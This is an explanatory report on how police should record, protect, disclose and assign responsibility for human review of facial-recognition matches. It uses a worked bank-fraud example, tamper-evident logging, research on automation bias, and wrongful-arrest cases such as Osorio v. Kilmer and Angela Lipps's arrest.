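Reviewers need not write at length about every candidate. A reviewer with a list of ten can choose one of OSAC's five conclusions for each, name one clear difference for every exclusion and write reasons only for the candidates that remain. The amount of writing can also depend on the kind of comparison. According to a summary from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS), a review "may require documentation", while a full examination needs detailed notes. For a live alert in the street, software could save the images,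 times and answers, and the officer could add her reasons after the encounter.

However, "may" is too weak for a review that can lead to an arrest, because a mistaken review would harm Peter Hale as much as a mistaken examination would.

### Three templates compared

Three sources each cover different parts of this specification: the AI Act's minimum log items, section 610.7.2 of the Fargo, North Dakota, Police Department's policy *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), and the 2022 minimum guidelines for documentation from FISWG, a professional group. Indiana attaches the FISWG guidelines to its own policy.

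| Information | AI Act, Article 12(3) | Fargo, 610.7.2 | FISWG guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | No | Name and position | Name and contact details |
| Purpose | No | Yes | If the requester gives it |
| Prior approval | No | Yes | No |
| Time of search | Start and end | No | Date |
| Probe | If the search led to a match | No | File name and source |
| Edits to the probe | No | No | Each step |
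| Database | Yes | No | Yes |
| Software version and settings | No | No | Suggested |
| Search results | No | Results and number of leads | Results |
| Similarity scores | No | No | Not specified |
| Who compared the faces | People who verified the result | Agency only | Practitioners' names |
| What each reviewer could see | No | No | No |
| Reasons for the conclusion | No | No | Yes |
| Other evidence of identity | No | Yes | No |
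| Later outcome | No | No | No |

Fargo's rules are strongest on approval, supporting evidence and later review, rather than on the comparison itself. The officer has to confirm that someone approved the search and list the other means used to support the identification, such as interviews or bank records. None of the other templates calls for that supporting evidence. A separate part of the policy requires a monthly review that includes case outcomes.

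But an officer could complete all six of Fargo's items without knowing who compared the faces. The officer has to name the agency that performed the comparison, such as the state intelligence centre, but not the analyst. The centre may have the analyst's name in its own files, but Hale's lawyer would have to find that out and request it. Fargo could fix this by adding the analyst's name, training status and conclusion to the list.

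FISWG's guidelines are the most complete on the comparison, but FISWG describes them as recommendations and leaves the second check to "agency procedures". OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Image Comparison Documentation* (2024) goes further, calling for the verifier's name, the date and the result, and the report has to state if nobody verified the match. The guide also calls for the number of candidates, the chosen candidate's rank and any departure from normal procedure, but not specifically for scores or what the verifier could see.

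The OSAC guide has been on OSAC's registry since February 2024, according to NIST, but it is not yet a finished industry standard. The standards body ASTM began work on it that May, and its *WK90918* (2024) page lists the guide as due for another ballot. An agency can adopt the guide's contents now.

### The same search recorded twice

Suppose a police unit searches for the man at the bank counter and files this record:

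> 12 March. Face search run on image from bank. Match confirmed: Peter Hale.

Every word is true. A full record of the same search might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | 12 March, 09:40. Detective Ward, city police, case 2207, fraud of 9,000 dollars |
| Purpose | Identify the man at the counter on 3 March. Bank staff do not know him |
| Probe | Still from counter camera, 14:06 by the camera's clock. Nobody has checked the clock. Usable, but left side of face in shadow |
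| Edits | 09:58, copy cropped and brightened. Search used the copy. Original kept |
| Database | Driving licence file, copy of 1 March, 5 million photographs, no filters |
| Software | Product and version on file. No threshold. Maximum of 10 candidates |
| Candidate list | Ten people. Hale first at 0.71, candidate 2 at 0.70, the rest below 0.64. Photographs saved |
| First reviewer | J. Brandt. Passed last test in January. May reject a match without permission |
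| Brandt's view | Original probe, then candidates one at a time in random order. No names. Scores after all conclusions |
| Brandt's decisions | 10:04, describes probe: "Dark patch on left cheek. Mark or image fault, can't tell." 10:15, Hale: support for common source. "Scar on left cheek, nostrils the same shape." Candidate 2: inconclusive. Other eight: excluded, with a difference noted for each. 10:16, sees scores, no change |
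| Second reviewer | R. Lowe. Passed last test in November. Same authority |
| Lowe's view | Same images in a different order. No names, scores or earlier answers |
| Lowe's decisions | 13:52, Hale: inconclusive. "Nostrils similar. Cheek too dark to use." Candidate 2: inconclusive. Other eight: excluded, with differences noted |
| Third reviewer | S. Pike. Passed last test in February. Same authority and view as Lowe |
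| Pike's decisions | 15:10, Hale: support for common source. "Nostrils and hairline similar." Candidate 2: inconclusive. Other eight: excluded, with differences noted |
| Disagreement | Two to one on Hale. Unit rule: a third reviewer decides, and nobody asks a fourth |
| Release | 15:30, to Detective Ward: "Two of three reviewers found support for common source. One found the images inconclusive. Nobody has checked the name on the licence." |
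| Outcome | 9 April. Hospital records place Hale on a ward on 3 March. Unit withdraws match and tells Ward and the prosecutor |

Only the full record can answer these questions:

- **Did any reviewer doubt the match?** Lowe found the images inconclusive.
- **Did seeing Hale change how a reviewer read the probe?** Brandt's "can't tell" became a scar after she saw his photograph.
- **Was there another plausible candidate?** Candidate 2 scored only 0.01 less than Hale, and no reviewer excluded him.
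- **Could the second reviewer have copied the first?** Lowe's screen did not show Brandt's answer.
- **Did the reviewers compare the edited image?** They used the original.
- **Could the software have returned an empty list?** With no threshold, it was bound to return ten people.
- **Did the still show the customer who made the withdrawal?** Nobody had checked the clock.
- **Who needs to know that the match was wrong?** Ward received it, and the prosecutor later had it too.

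The detective could have used several of these answers before the arrest. She might have checked the clock or looked into candidate 2, but the sparse record gave her no reason to do either.

### Logins and locked decisions

A complete record is of little use if someone can change it unnoticed. The simplest protection is a separate login for every person. Indiana's policy forbids staff to share usernames and passwords and requires the system to log who started each query. If Brandt and Lowe shared an account, no one could tell from the log whether two people had checked Hale or one person had pressed the button twice. The system should also block the same account from making both checks.

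Each decision should lock when the reviewer saves it, before anyone else's answer becomes visible. Otherwise Lowe could talk to Brandt, return to his form and change "inconclusive" to "support". He can still change his answer, but the system should save the new one as a second entry with its own time and reason.

Corrections work the same way. If Brandt types the wrong licence number, she adds an entry that gives the right one and identifies the mistake. The original stays in place because another officer may already have acted on it, for example by visiting the wrong address.

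### A chain of three entries

Locks on a screen do not stop a system administrator, who may be able to edit the stored data directly. *Hash chaining* makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any text or image into a short code, and changing even one letter produces a completely different code. For each entry, the system calculates

*code*ₙ = *H*(*entry*ₙ, *code*ₙ₋₁)

where *H* is the hash function. Each code therefore depends on the entry itself and on the code before it. With invented codes, shortened to four characters, the decisions about Hale would look like this:

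| Entry | Content | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:15, Brandt: support | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 13:52, Lowe: inconclusive | 7c1e | b04a |
| 3 | 15:10, Pike: support | b04a | 29f3 |

If an administrator changes Lowe's answer to "support", anyone who recalculates the code for entry 2 will get a different one, say e85d, while entry 3 still contains b04a. The mismatch shows that someone altered the chain. Real codes are much longer, so an administrator has no practical way to write a different entry that produces the same code.

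The administrator could recalculate the codes for entries 2 and 3 as well. The chain would then be consistent again and would end in a new code, perhaps 91d0. He could also delete entry 3, and the first two would still fit together. A hash chain kept by one organisation therefore gives little protection against someone who controls the whole chain.

### Timestamps and outside copies

The remedy is to send the number of entries and the latest code to someone else. If an inspector's office had received "three entries, ending in 29f3" that afternoon, neither the rewritten chain nor the chain with a missing entry would match that record. The inspector needs only the number and the code, not Hale's photograph.

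A *trusted timestamp* does a similar job. The police send the code to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and digitally signs both. This proves that the record existed by that moment, so nobody could write it in June and claim it dated from March. It does not prove when the event took place. If Lowe decided at 13:52 but the system sent nothing until midnight, someone could have changed his answer during the ten hours in between.

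*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission community site, argues that an outsider should be able to check a log without trusting its owner or using its owner's software. It proposes a digital signature on every entry, plus sequence numbers that reveal gaps. If a log holds entries 0 and 2, the checking program reports that entry 1 is missing. This is sound advice for disputes in which the police are defending their own conduct. But the post promotes its author's own tool, and its claim that the AI Act already requires this kind of proof is overstated, because Article 12 does not mention signatures or outside verification.

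Codes can reveal that a record was changed but can't restore the original. Restoring it requires another body to hold a full copy, which means storing face images in more places. An encrypted copy is a reasonable compromise, with the storage company holding the file and a court or inspector holding the key.

Someone outside the agency should also review the records. The Los Angeles Office of the Inspector General audited the city police's photo-comparison documents from 2021, reviewed the department's own inspection, and found that staff were complying with the department's order. Such an audit can show that officers followed the rules, but a match made under those rules can still be wrong.

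### Why none of this proves that the reviewer looked

If Lowe pressed "inconclusive" while reading his email, the chain would still preserve that answer. His login would show that someone used his account, and the timestamp would show that the answer existed that afternoon, but neither would show that he had compared the faces.

Screen data gives limited evidence of whether a reviewer checked a match. A reviewer who never opened Hale's photograph can't have compared it, and a decision made after two seconds is suspect. But the photograph could also stay open for five minutes while the reviewer was away. Specific reasons for the decision are better evidence, since Lowe could hardly describe the dark cheek without looking at it, unless he copied the description from somebody else. Only tests with known answers can show how well a reviewer checks.

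The protections also can't reveal a search that never entered the system. An officer who asks a friend in another force to run a face leaves no gap in his own department's chain. In the Miles case, the State Police's lack of any record did not mean that nobody had searched. Fargo reduces this risk by letting officers send requests only to approved intelligence centres and banning requests to other police agencies or private companies.

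### Deleting faces without losing the evidence

Hale will want the police to delete his image once they have cleared him. Indiana's policy provides for something close to this, since the centre purges people as soon as it learns they have been confirmed innocent. But Hale may also want to sue, and his lawyer will then need the list on which he appeared. An immediate and complete purge would remove the best evidence of how the mistake happened.

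The policy may not go that far. It allows the centre to keep search results in an audit log for audit purposes only, and other rules apply once an image has entered a case file. It also says that the centre will not use early removal to interfere deliberately with a lawful complaint. This suggests that the police could remove Hale from every system that officers can search, but keep a sealed copy that only a court, an inspector or Hale's lawyer can open.

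Unsuccessful searches raise the same problem. Fargo purges unmatched probes according to its retention schedule. In 2022, the Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center said it would not keep lawfully obtained probes of unknown suspects, but its 2026 policy treats them as tips and keeps them for a period. The newer policy gives the people in the pictures less privacy, but it helps a defendant whom an earlier search failed to find. If police ran a search in February on a database that contained Hale's photograph, and he did not appear on the list, his lawyer could use that to challenge the match in March.

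Deleting images can also break a hash chain if the images are part of its entries. The system should therefore store each image separately and put only its hash in the chain. When the retention period ends, the police delete the image and add an entry with the date and the name of the person who deleted it. The rest of the chain can still be verified.

A plain code is not anonymous, though, because anyone with the licence file could calculate the code of each of the five million photographs and find the match. To prevent this, the system can add a long random number to the image before calculating the code, and delete that number along with the image.

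The retention period should depend on what happened after the search. The NYPD sets its period by the final outcome of the case, and a prosecuted case stays open until the defendant has exhausted all appeals. For an arrest, that is a better rule than a fixed six months. If the search produced no lead and nobody acted on it, the police can delete the faces much sooner and keep only a note that the search took place. For a wrongful arrest, the period should also cover the time the person has to bring a claim.

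### The reviewers' own privacy

A full record also reveals information about Brandt, Lowe and Pike, including their test results, working speed and every mistake they make. Some of them may fear retaliation if a defendant learns who identified him. The version released to the detective can therefore identify them by staff number, with their names in a separate file that a judge or inspector can open. Omitting the names altogether, as Fargo's list does for analysts, protects the reviewers more than necessary and makes it impossible to check their qualifications from the police report.

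Managers also need to limit what they collect. Recording when a reviewer opened an image helps to reconstruct a decision, but continuously recording her face or keystrokes would add little and make the job unpleasant. CEN-CENELEC's draft logging standard has a section on log protection and privacy, so European vendors may eventually receive more detailed rules.

### Giving the record to the defence

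The court rejected New Jersey prosecutors' argument that the face search was irrelevant to the case against Miles because they would not use it at trial. Fasciale explained that the details could help Miles challenge the investigation, question the witnesses who identified him and suggest that another person on the list was guilty. The last use is a strong reason to keep the candidates who were not selected, since the defense could not see the alternatives in a record that named only the defendant.

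The court ordered the state to disclose which tools and materials it had used and how it had used them. It rejected a fixed checklist of 13 items from an earlier case, but said this basic information would usually be the minimum for a fair trial. According to the State of New Jersey's *Appellant's response to amicus brief* (2026), prosecutors had already handed over the investigation report, the Instagram photograph and the candidate list. Among other omissions, these did not clearly explain where the search had run.

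The court did not order the state to hand over the software's source code. Under New Jersey law, if the state shows good reason to keep such information secret, the defendant must show a particular need for it. Miles did not yet know whether he needed the code. A full record would help him decide because it would include the software version. An expert could then look for test results for that product and see whether they raised questions that could be answered only by examining the code.

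Disclosure exposes the other people on the list, who are probably all innocent. A judge can limit the exposure by letting the defence lawyer and an expert see the photographs without giving copies to the defendant. Replacing names with candidate numbers also helps, as long as the lawyer can ask for a name when there is reason to investigate that person.

The defence has to know about the search before it can ask for the record. Fargo's policy handles this well by requiring officers who used face recognition to document the search in any arrest report. In New York, the NYPD passes the information to prosecutors, who disclose it under the state's rules. The "possible match report" in the case file includes the probe and a warning that the match is not enough for an arrest, but the policy's description of the report does not mention the reviewers' names or reasons, which prosecutors can't disclose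 unless someone records them.

### Searches that cross agencies

The risk of losing information grows when one agency asks another to search. In the earlier New Jersey case, police investigated a man named Arteaga for robbery. Biometric Update's *Attorneys, digital rights advocates want facial recognition process open to discovery* says a search in New Jersey reportedly found no matches before the NYPD identified him. According to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024), Arteaga complained that police had sent the image to New York "with no documented reason". His lawyer asked for the original photograph, any edits to it, and the qualifications of the analyst who ran the search.

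Searching a second database can be reasonable, since the culprit may live in another state. But each new database adds more lookalikes, so the record has to include every earlier search for the same person, even those that found nobody, and a reason for each new search.

Every agency that handles a request should use the same search number. The agency that runs the comparison should keep the software settings, the candidate list and the reviewers' decisions, and send the requester a copy. The requester should keep the case details and report the outcome. If a search is negative, Indiana tells the requester but does not send the images its analyst examined. This protects the people in the images, but it also means Indiana has the only copy if a court later asks whom the analyst rejected.

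Investigators have to report the outcome to the centre that ran the search. Indiana purges an innocent person's information only after someone notifies it. If Detective Ward clears Hale but forgets to tell the centre, Hale's photograph can remain in its files as a lead.

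## Who answers for a confirmed match

If Detective Ward forgets to tell the centre that Hale is innocent, she has made a different mistake from the reviewer who took him for the man in the still. Answering for a match can mean explaining it, correcting it or compensating for the harm it caused, and one person needn't do all three. The software can't do any of them because an AI system has no agency of its own, a problem that *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) examines in police work. The people around the system have to share the responsibility, and a fair way to divide it is by what each of them could know and what each had the power to stop.

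### What each person can know and stop

| Role | What they can know | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Where the probe came from and why police need a name | A search with no good reason or a useless image |
| First reviewer | How good the probe is and how closely the faces match | A match she doubts, if her rejection stands |
| Second reviewer | The same, without the first answer | The same |
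| Supervisor who releases the result | Every reviewer's answer and test results | The release, or wording that hides a doubt |
| Officer who acts | The name check, the alibi and all other evidence | The warrant request and the arrest |
| Head of the organisation | Workload, training and errors across many cases | The use of the system |
| Software provider | Test results and known weaknesses | Unsafe default settings and misleading sales claims |

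The full record of the search for the bank fraudster shows that Brandt and Pike supported the match to Hale, while Lowe found the images inconclusive. All three were judging a close lookalike, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show that anyone was careless. Brandt should still explain why at 10:15 she called a patch a scar when she couldn't identify it at 10:04. Lowe recorded his doubt and has nothing to answer for. The unit's tie-break rule let the other two outvote him, and whoever wrote that rule should be able to defend it.

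The supervisor told Ward about the disagreement and warned her that nobody had checked the name. If Ward then asked for a warrant without finding out where Hale had been on 3 March, the arrest would be mainly her responsibility, because the reviewers never had a chance to ask him.

In the United States, a judge also has to approve the warrant. The National Center for State Courts' guidance for these judges, *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications*, calls for rigorous assessment even when they have to decide quickly. But a judge can only assess what the officer puts in the application. According to the ACLU of Ohio, police in Cleveland got a warrant to search a murder suspect's home without telling the judge that they were relying on face recognition. The trial judge later suppressed the evidence, and prosecutors appealed.

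Several agencies may share these roles. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports that Robert Dillon, whom Florida police wrongly arrested, is suing a city and officers from three agencies, one of which runs the search system. In a Kentucky case that reached a ruling in November 2026, one detective seems to have filled most of the roles himself.

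### The arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio

On 30 August 2024, a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller thought his Texas driving licence was fake and refused, and he left. Security cameras had a clear view of his face. According to *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, Diario Judicial's account of the ruling, Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the footage through a face recognition system. The software linked it to a police booking photograph of Osorio and to a Facebook profile in another name. Kilmer concluded that the profile was also Osorio's, for reasons that do not appear in the case file.

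Osorio and the man at the bank were both Black and had facial hair, but judging by the images in the file, their head shapes, haircuts, features and complexions all differed. Kilmer nevertheless signed a criminal complaint that did not mention face recognition. In it, he stated that he had found the booking photograph with investigative tools, compared it with the video and found that the men matched.

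Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he stayed in jail until he got bail on 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. In May, prosecutors permanently dropped the charges because Osorio had shown that he was at work in Nebraska, where he lived, when the man presented the cheque.

According to this account, Kilmer requested the search, ran it, made the only comparison and asked for the arrest. A second reviewer might have stopped the case within a minute by looking at the two photographs.

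### Why the judge let the suit continue

Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer asked the court to rule in his favor on the written claims alone, before either side gathered evidence. US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused on 6 November 2026. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, quotes him as ruling out arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

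A valid warrant normally protects an officer against a claim of false arrest. The protection fails if the officer obtained the warrant with statements that he knew were false or misleading, or that he made with reckless disregard for the truth, and if the rest of the application would not establish probable cause. Meredith therefore read Kilmer's complaint without the sentence about investigative tools and matching photographs. The rest described the crime but did not connect Osorio to it.

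The police department's policy also counted against Kilmer because it gave him notice that face recognition could provide leads but could not establish probable cause without further investigation. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy has the same limit.

Kilmer relied on an earlier case, *Snyder v. United States*, in which an officer's failure to verify information did not make an arrest unlawful. Meredith saw *Snyder* as different because nobody had accused the officer of misleading a judge, and because the unverified information came from an FBI file, which Meredith considered a very different source from an AI system.

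Kilmer also claimed *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. He argued that no earlier case had held that relying only on face recognition was unconstitutional. Meredith answered that Osorio didn't need such a case, because courts had already barred officers from basing probable cause on unreliable evidence and from obtaining arrests with recklessly false statements.

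Meredith added that the case was obvious enough to need no precedent. He gave the example of a detective who walks down a street asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether each passer-by robbed a bank. When the answer is yes, the detective requests a warrant and tells the judge that he used investigative tools. Meredith accepted that face recognition was probably more reliable than the toy, but he thought that trusting either one without question was much the same in principle.

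The comparison understates the software's reliability, because a good match, unlike a toy's answer, makes it more likely that two photographs show the same person. But the argument doesn't depend on the two being equally unreliable. Kilmer allegedly did nothing to check whether the result was right, and he did not tell the court that issued the warrant where the result had come from.

### What the ruling leaves open

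Meredith had to accept Osorio's version of events at this stage. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still receive immunity if evidence shows that he investigated more than Osorio alleges. According to Diario Judicial, the judge gave Kilmer 14 days to respond to the amended claim and scheduled a hearing for 19 November to review the timetable. No court has yet found that Kilmer violated Osorio's rights. A ruling by one district judge also does not bind others.

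It is also unclear how the case would have gone if Kilmer had been honest about the search. The ruling rests on allegations that Kilmer relied on the match alone and concealed it. An officer who disclosed that a face recognition match was the only evidence would have committed only the first fault. The judge should then refuse the warrant, but if the judge granted it, the officer would have a stronger defence than Kilmer has.

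Meredith also did not decide what counts as corroboration. Eurasia Review argues that human review is not independent evidence merely because a person looks at the same photographs. A police force might argue instead that two trained reviewers who independently confirm a match have corroborated it. The first view is more convincing, because no number of reviewers could have learned from the photographs that Osorio was at work in Nebraska.

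A lineup can protect an officer from liability even when police found the suspect through face recognition. In August 2025, a federal judge in Detroit dismissed Porcha Woodruff's suit against the officer who had prepared the warrant for her arrest (White, Associated Press, *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*). The victim had picked Woodruff from a lineup that followed a face search, and the officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would clear her. In Florida, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer who sought Dillon's arrest knew of a number-plate search that placed Dillon's vehicles outside the county, but omitted the search from his application. Courts ask what the officer knew, so an officer who investigates less may be less likely to be held liable. A rule about what officers must find out before they apply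 for a warrant would remove that advantage.

### The Detroit settlement

Detroit accepted such a rule in 2024 and paid Robert Williams $300,000 to settle his lawsuit. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) recounts how police took Williams from his home in front of his family in January 2020 and held him overnight, after face recognition wrongly linked him to images from a shop's security cameras.

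Under the settlement, police may not hold a lineup based only on a face recognition lead, or seek an arrest warrant based only on the lead and a witness's choice from the resulting lineup. Detectives have to document independent, reliable evidence, and a supervisor has to review it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, said the settlement also required training and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The court can enforce the agreement for four years.

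These terms assign responsibility to people whom a suit against one detective may not reach. If Florence had used the same procedure, a supervisor would have asked Kilmer for his independent evidence before Kilmer went to court. According to Osorio, there was none. The supervisor would then have had to stop the application or answer for letting it through.

White reported in August 2025 that Detroit police no longer make arrests based solely on face recognition or on lineups generated from it, but this describes the policy and is not an independent test of whether officers follow it. The audit of old cases could identify more people whom police arrested on weak evidence, but it would provide little information about conduct under the new rules. To test compliance, an auditor would need to take recent warrant applications, remove the face match and the lineup from each, and count how many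 still connect the suspect to the crime.

### Whether accountability makes people check more carefully

A lawsuit over a wrongful arrest comes too late to keep an innocent person out of jail. Naming the reviewer prevents such an arrest only if she checks the match more carefully because she expects to answer for the result.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this idea in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes recommended the wrong action. They could check the aid against more reliable instruments. The researchers made some students answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and others for narrower parts of the task or for nothing. Those answerable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong recommendations.

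The results therefore depended on what people had to answer for. A police manager who only asks reviewers about their backlog holds them accountable for speed, and this experiment gives no reason to expect that this would improve their checks.

Professionals may respond less to such instructions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* (1998) that telling airline pilots they would have to justify their decisions had no clear effect. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible.

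In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to select job applicants with the help of an AI system. Some participants first read that the system could make mistakes, some read that they themselves were responsible for the decision, and the rest received only general information. The warning about mistakes made people check more thoroughly, but the reminder of responsibility did not. A similar warning about mistakes did not protect Fysh and Bindemann's students from wrong labels, however.

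The results may differ because the flight students expected to account for their performance, while the recruiters only read a statement about responsibility. Recording a reviewer's name in a log is more like giving her that statement to read, unless someone regularly checks the log and asks her about her decisions. None of these experiments involved comparing faces, so the size of any benefit for reviewers is unknown.

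It also matters who asks a reviewer to explain a match. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of earlier research, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose opinion they don't know. It also helps if that person is well informed, cares about accuracy and asks how they reached the decision, not only how it turned out. When people know what their questioner wants to hear, they tend to say it. Detective Ward wants a suspect, so Brandt should explain her decisions to someone outside the investigation.

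### How penalties change the answers

Accountability can also change a reviewer's answers without improving her eyesight. Let *B* be the penalty she expects for confirming a false match and *M* the penalty for rejecting a true one. If she wants to keep her expected penalty as low as possible, she should confirm only when the probability that the faces match is greater than

*B* / (*B* + *M*)

If the penalties for a false match and a missed match are equal, she confirms any match that is more likely than not to be correct. If the penalty for a false match is nine times as large, she needs to be 90% sure. That threshold may suit a unit whose matches lead to arrests. But most missed matches are never discovered, so *M* may be close to zero, in which case she is safest confirming almost nobody. In the terms of the earlier experiments, the penalties change her response bias without changing her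 sensitivity.

The opposite happens when the organisation rewards confirmations. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that a former security officer at a casino in Reno, Nevada, testified that guards were under constant pressure to make arrests based on face recognition alerts. He estimated that about half of the alerts were false, while the casino's security director put the share at around 10%. Managers can limit both distortions by including known true and false matches in a reviewer's work and judging her on both.

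### When the nearest person takes the blame

The main objection to naming reviewers is that it gives an organisation someone to blame. Elish (2019) calls this a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator closest to a failure can similarly absorb the blame for a complex system they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

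A reviewer can easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame for errors she had little power to prevent. She doesn't choose the software, the size of the database or the threshold, and she may not choose how long she can look. Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers accepted 21% of the hardest false matches. A reviewer who does the same and sees ten such matches has about a 91% chance of confirming at least one (1 − 0.79^10). If an organisation dismissed each reviewer after her first false confirmation, it would soon need new reviewers, who would make the same mistakes.

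Blame also shifted from superiors to a new police officer in Reno, who arrested a man after a casino's facial recognition system had matched the man to someone else. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer took full responsibility under oath. But he had phoned his sergeant about the man's conflicting identity documents, the sergeant had told him to make the arrest, and the force had no policy on facial recognition. The officer was holding the documents and could have given them more weight, but his admission doesn't cover the sergeant's order or the missing policy. Biometric Update adds that, according to court records, a detective who later concluded that the arrest was wrongful was ordered not to write a report about it.

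Green (2022) extends the objection to whole policies. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Worse, he argues, the promise of human oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review and approve the plan.

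The face comparison experiments support much of this, but reviewers still reject most false matches in several tests, so the experiments don't show that checks are useless. Demanding evidence, as Green does, is therefore better than abolishing the check, and agencies can supply that evidence without hiding who made each decision.

### Why the names are still necessary

Leaving out the names would not make the blame fairer. If Hale's file records only that "the unit" confirmed the match, the chief can still blame the reviewers, and Lowe can't prove that he had doubts. A record with names can clear people as well as implicate them. It can also include the manager who set the workload and the supervisor who released the result, which makes it harder to blame only the lowest-ranking staff.

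Recording names also helps to correct other errors. If Brandt tends to read marks in poor images as scars, she may have confirmed other false matches besides Hale's. A supervisor who knows Brandt made the comparison can have her other cases rechecked and give her more training. Without her name, the unit would have to recheck everyone's work or ignore the problem.

Whether an injured person has a case may depend on knowing the name of the person who confirmed the match. Osorio sued under a federal statute that allows claims against those who violate people's constitutional rights while acting with state authority. A city is liable under that statute only if its own policy, custom or failure to train caused the violation, so employing the officer is not enough. Killinger, the man arrested in Reno, is trying to prove that the city's failure to train caused the violation of his rights.

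An officer named in a suit rarely pays the damages. Schwartz (2014), in *Police Indemnification*, studied civil rights cases against police in dozens of American jurisdictions and found that governments paid about 99.98% of the money that plaintiffs recovered. Naming an individual is therefore less unfair, but that individual also has less financial reason to be careful. The employer has a reason to improve its checks because it bears the cost, though a large city may find it cheaper to pay an occasional settlement than to improve them.

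### When it is fair to hold a reviewer responsible

A reviewer can fairly answer for a match if she had enough time, training and information to judge it and the authority to reject it. If any of these was missing, responsibility should pass to the person who could have provided it.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | Who answers if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Freedom to finish the comparison without a quota or countdown | The manager who set the workload |
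| Training | A recent pass on a test with similar images | The head of the organisation |
| Information | The original probe, the dates of both images and the product's known weaknesses | Whoever withheld it, including the provider |
| Authority | A rejection that stands without a supervisor's consent | The supervisor who overruled her |

Time pressure and workload do not excuse every mistake. A reviewer with only ten seconds can still press "inconclusive", and one who confirms a match without opening the photograph is at fault however busy she is. It would be unreasonable to blame an officer who has only seconds to check a live alert for missing a difference in the shape of a man's ears, but it is fair to hold her responsible for what she does next, such as handcuffing him before asking his name.

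Providers often try to pass on their share of the responsibility with a warning. The ACLU of Ohio notes that search results from Clearview AI, a face search company, include a disclaimer about reliability. A disclaimer helps if it tells the reviewer something she can use, for example that false matches are more common with blurred images. It does much less to excuse a provider that knows its customers treat the first result as an identification and still sells them a product that shows one name in large type.

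Reviewers also need a way to report that the conditions are missing. If Lowe has 60 candidates to judge in an hour, he can write "inconclusive, one minute available" in the record and send the entry to his manager. If the manager reads it and leaves the workload as it is, she should answer for the mistakes that follow.

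## How checked face matches led to wrongful arrests

Reviewers can make mistakes even when they have far more than one minute for each candidate. The officer who sought Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida looked at the pictures himself and had seven months between the face search and his warrant application. Police also arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee and Jalil Richardson in North Carolina after someone compared the faces and accepted the software's match. In a fourth case, the software identified the face correctly, but deputies in Jacksonville still arrested the wrong man.

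Lipps and Dillon have both sued. No court has ruled on the facts of either case, so their lawyers' claims about the officers are still allegations.

### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a forged card

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and forged cards to take money from banks in Fargo, North Dakota, and neighbouring West Fargo. The West Fargo police had a licence for Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of pictures, many copied from the internet. An investigator searched it with the photograph on one of the forged cards. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, the software returned a social media photograph of Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee.

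Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* reports that West Fargo's police chief later described the result as a "potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps". His department gave her name to Fargo's detectives at their request. It lacked the evidence to charge anyone in its own theft case, so it did not seek charges.

A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media pictures and driving licence, and she became a suspect. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* reports that Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted in March 2026 that his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance photographs. West Fargo had searched only with the card. The detective probably thought he was confirming a software match between the thief's face and Lipps's,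 but he may have been the first person to compare them.

Zibolski's account leaves open whose face was on the card. The software returned a lookalike if the thief used her own photograph or another stranger's, but she could have used a photograph of Lipps, in which case the software matched the face correctly. Most news reports call the result a false match, which may be correct, but nobody has established it.

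Prosecutors reviewed the case, a judge issued a warrant, and US Marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent 108 days in jail in Tennessee. The police timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* covers the rest:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October | The jail in Fargo's county books Lipps in |
| 5 December | Fargo police learn that she is there |
| 12 December | Her lawyer tells them about her alibi |
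| 19 December | A detective interviews her |
| 23 December | The prosecutor, judge and detective agree to dismiss the charges |
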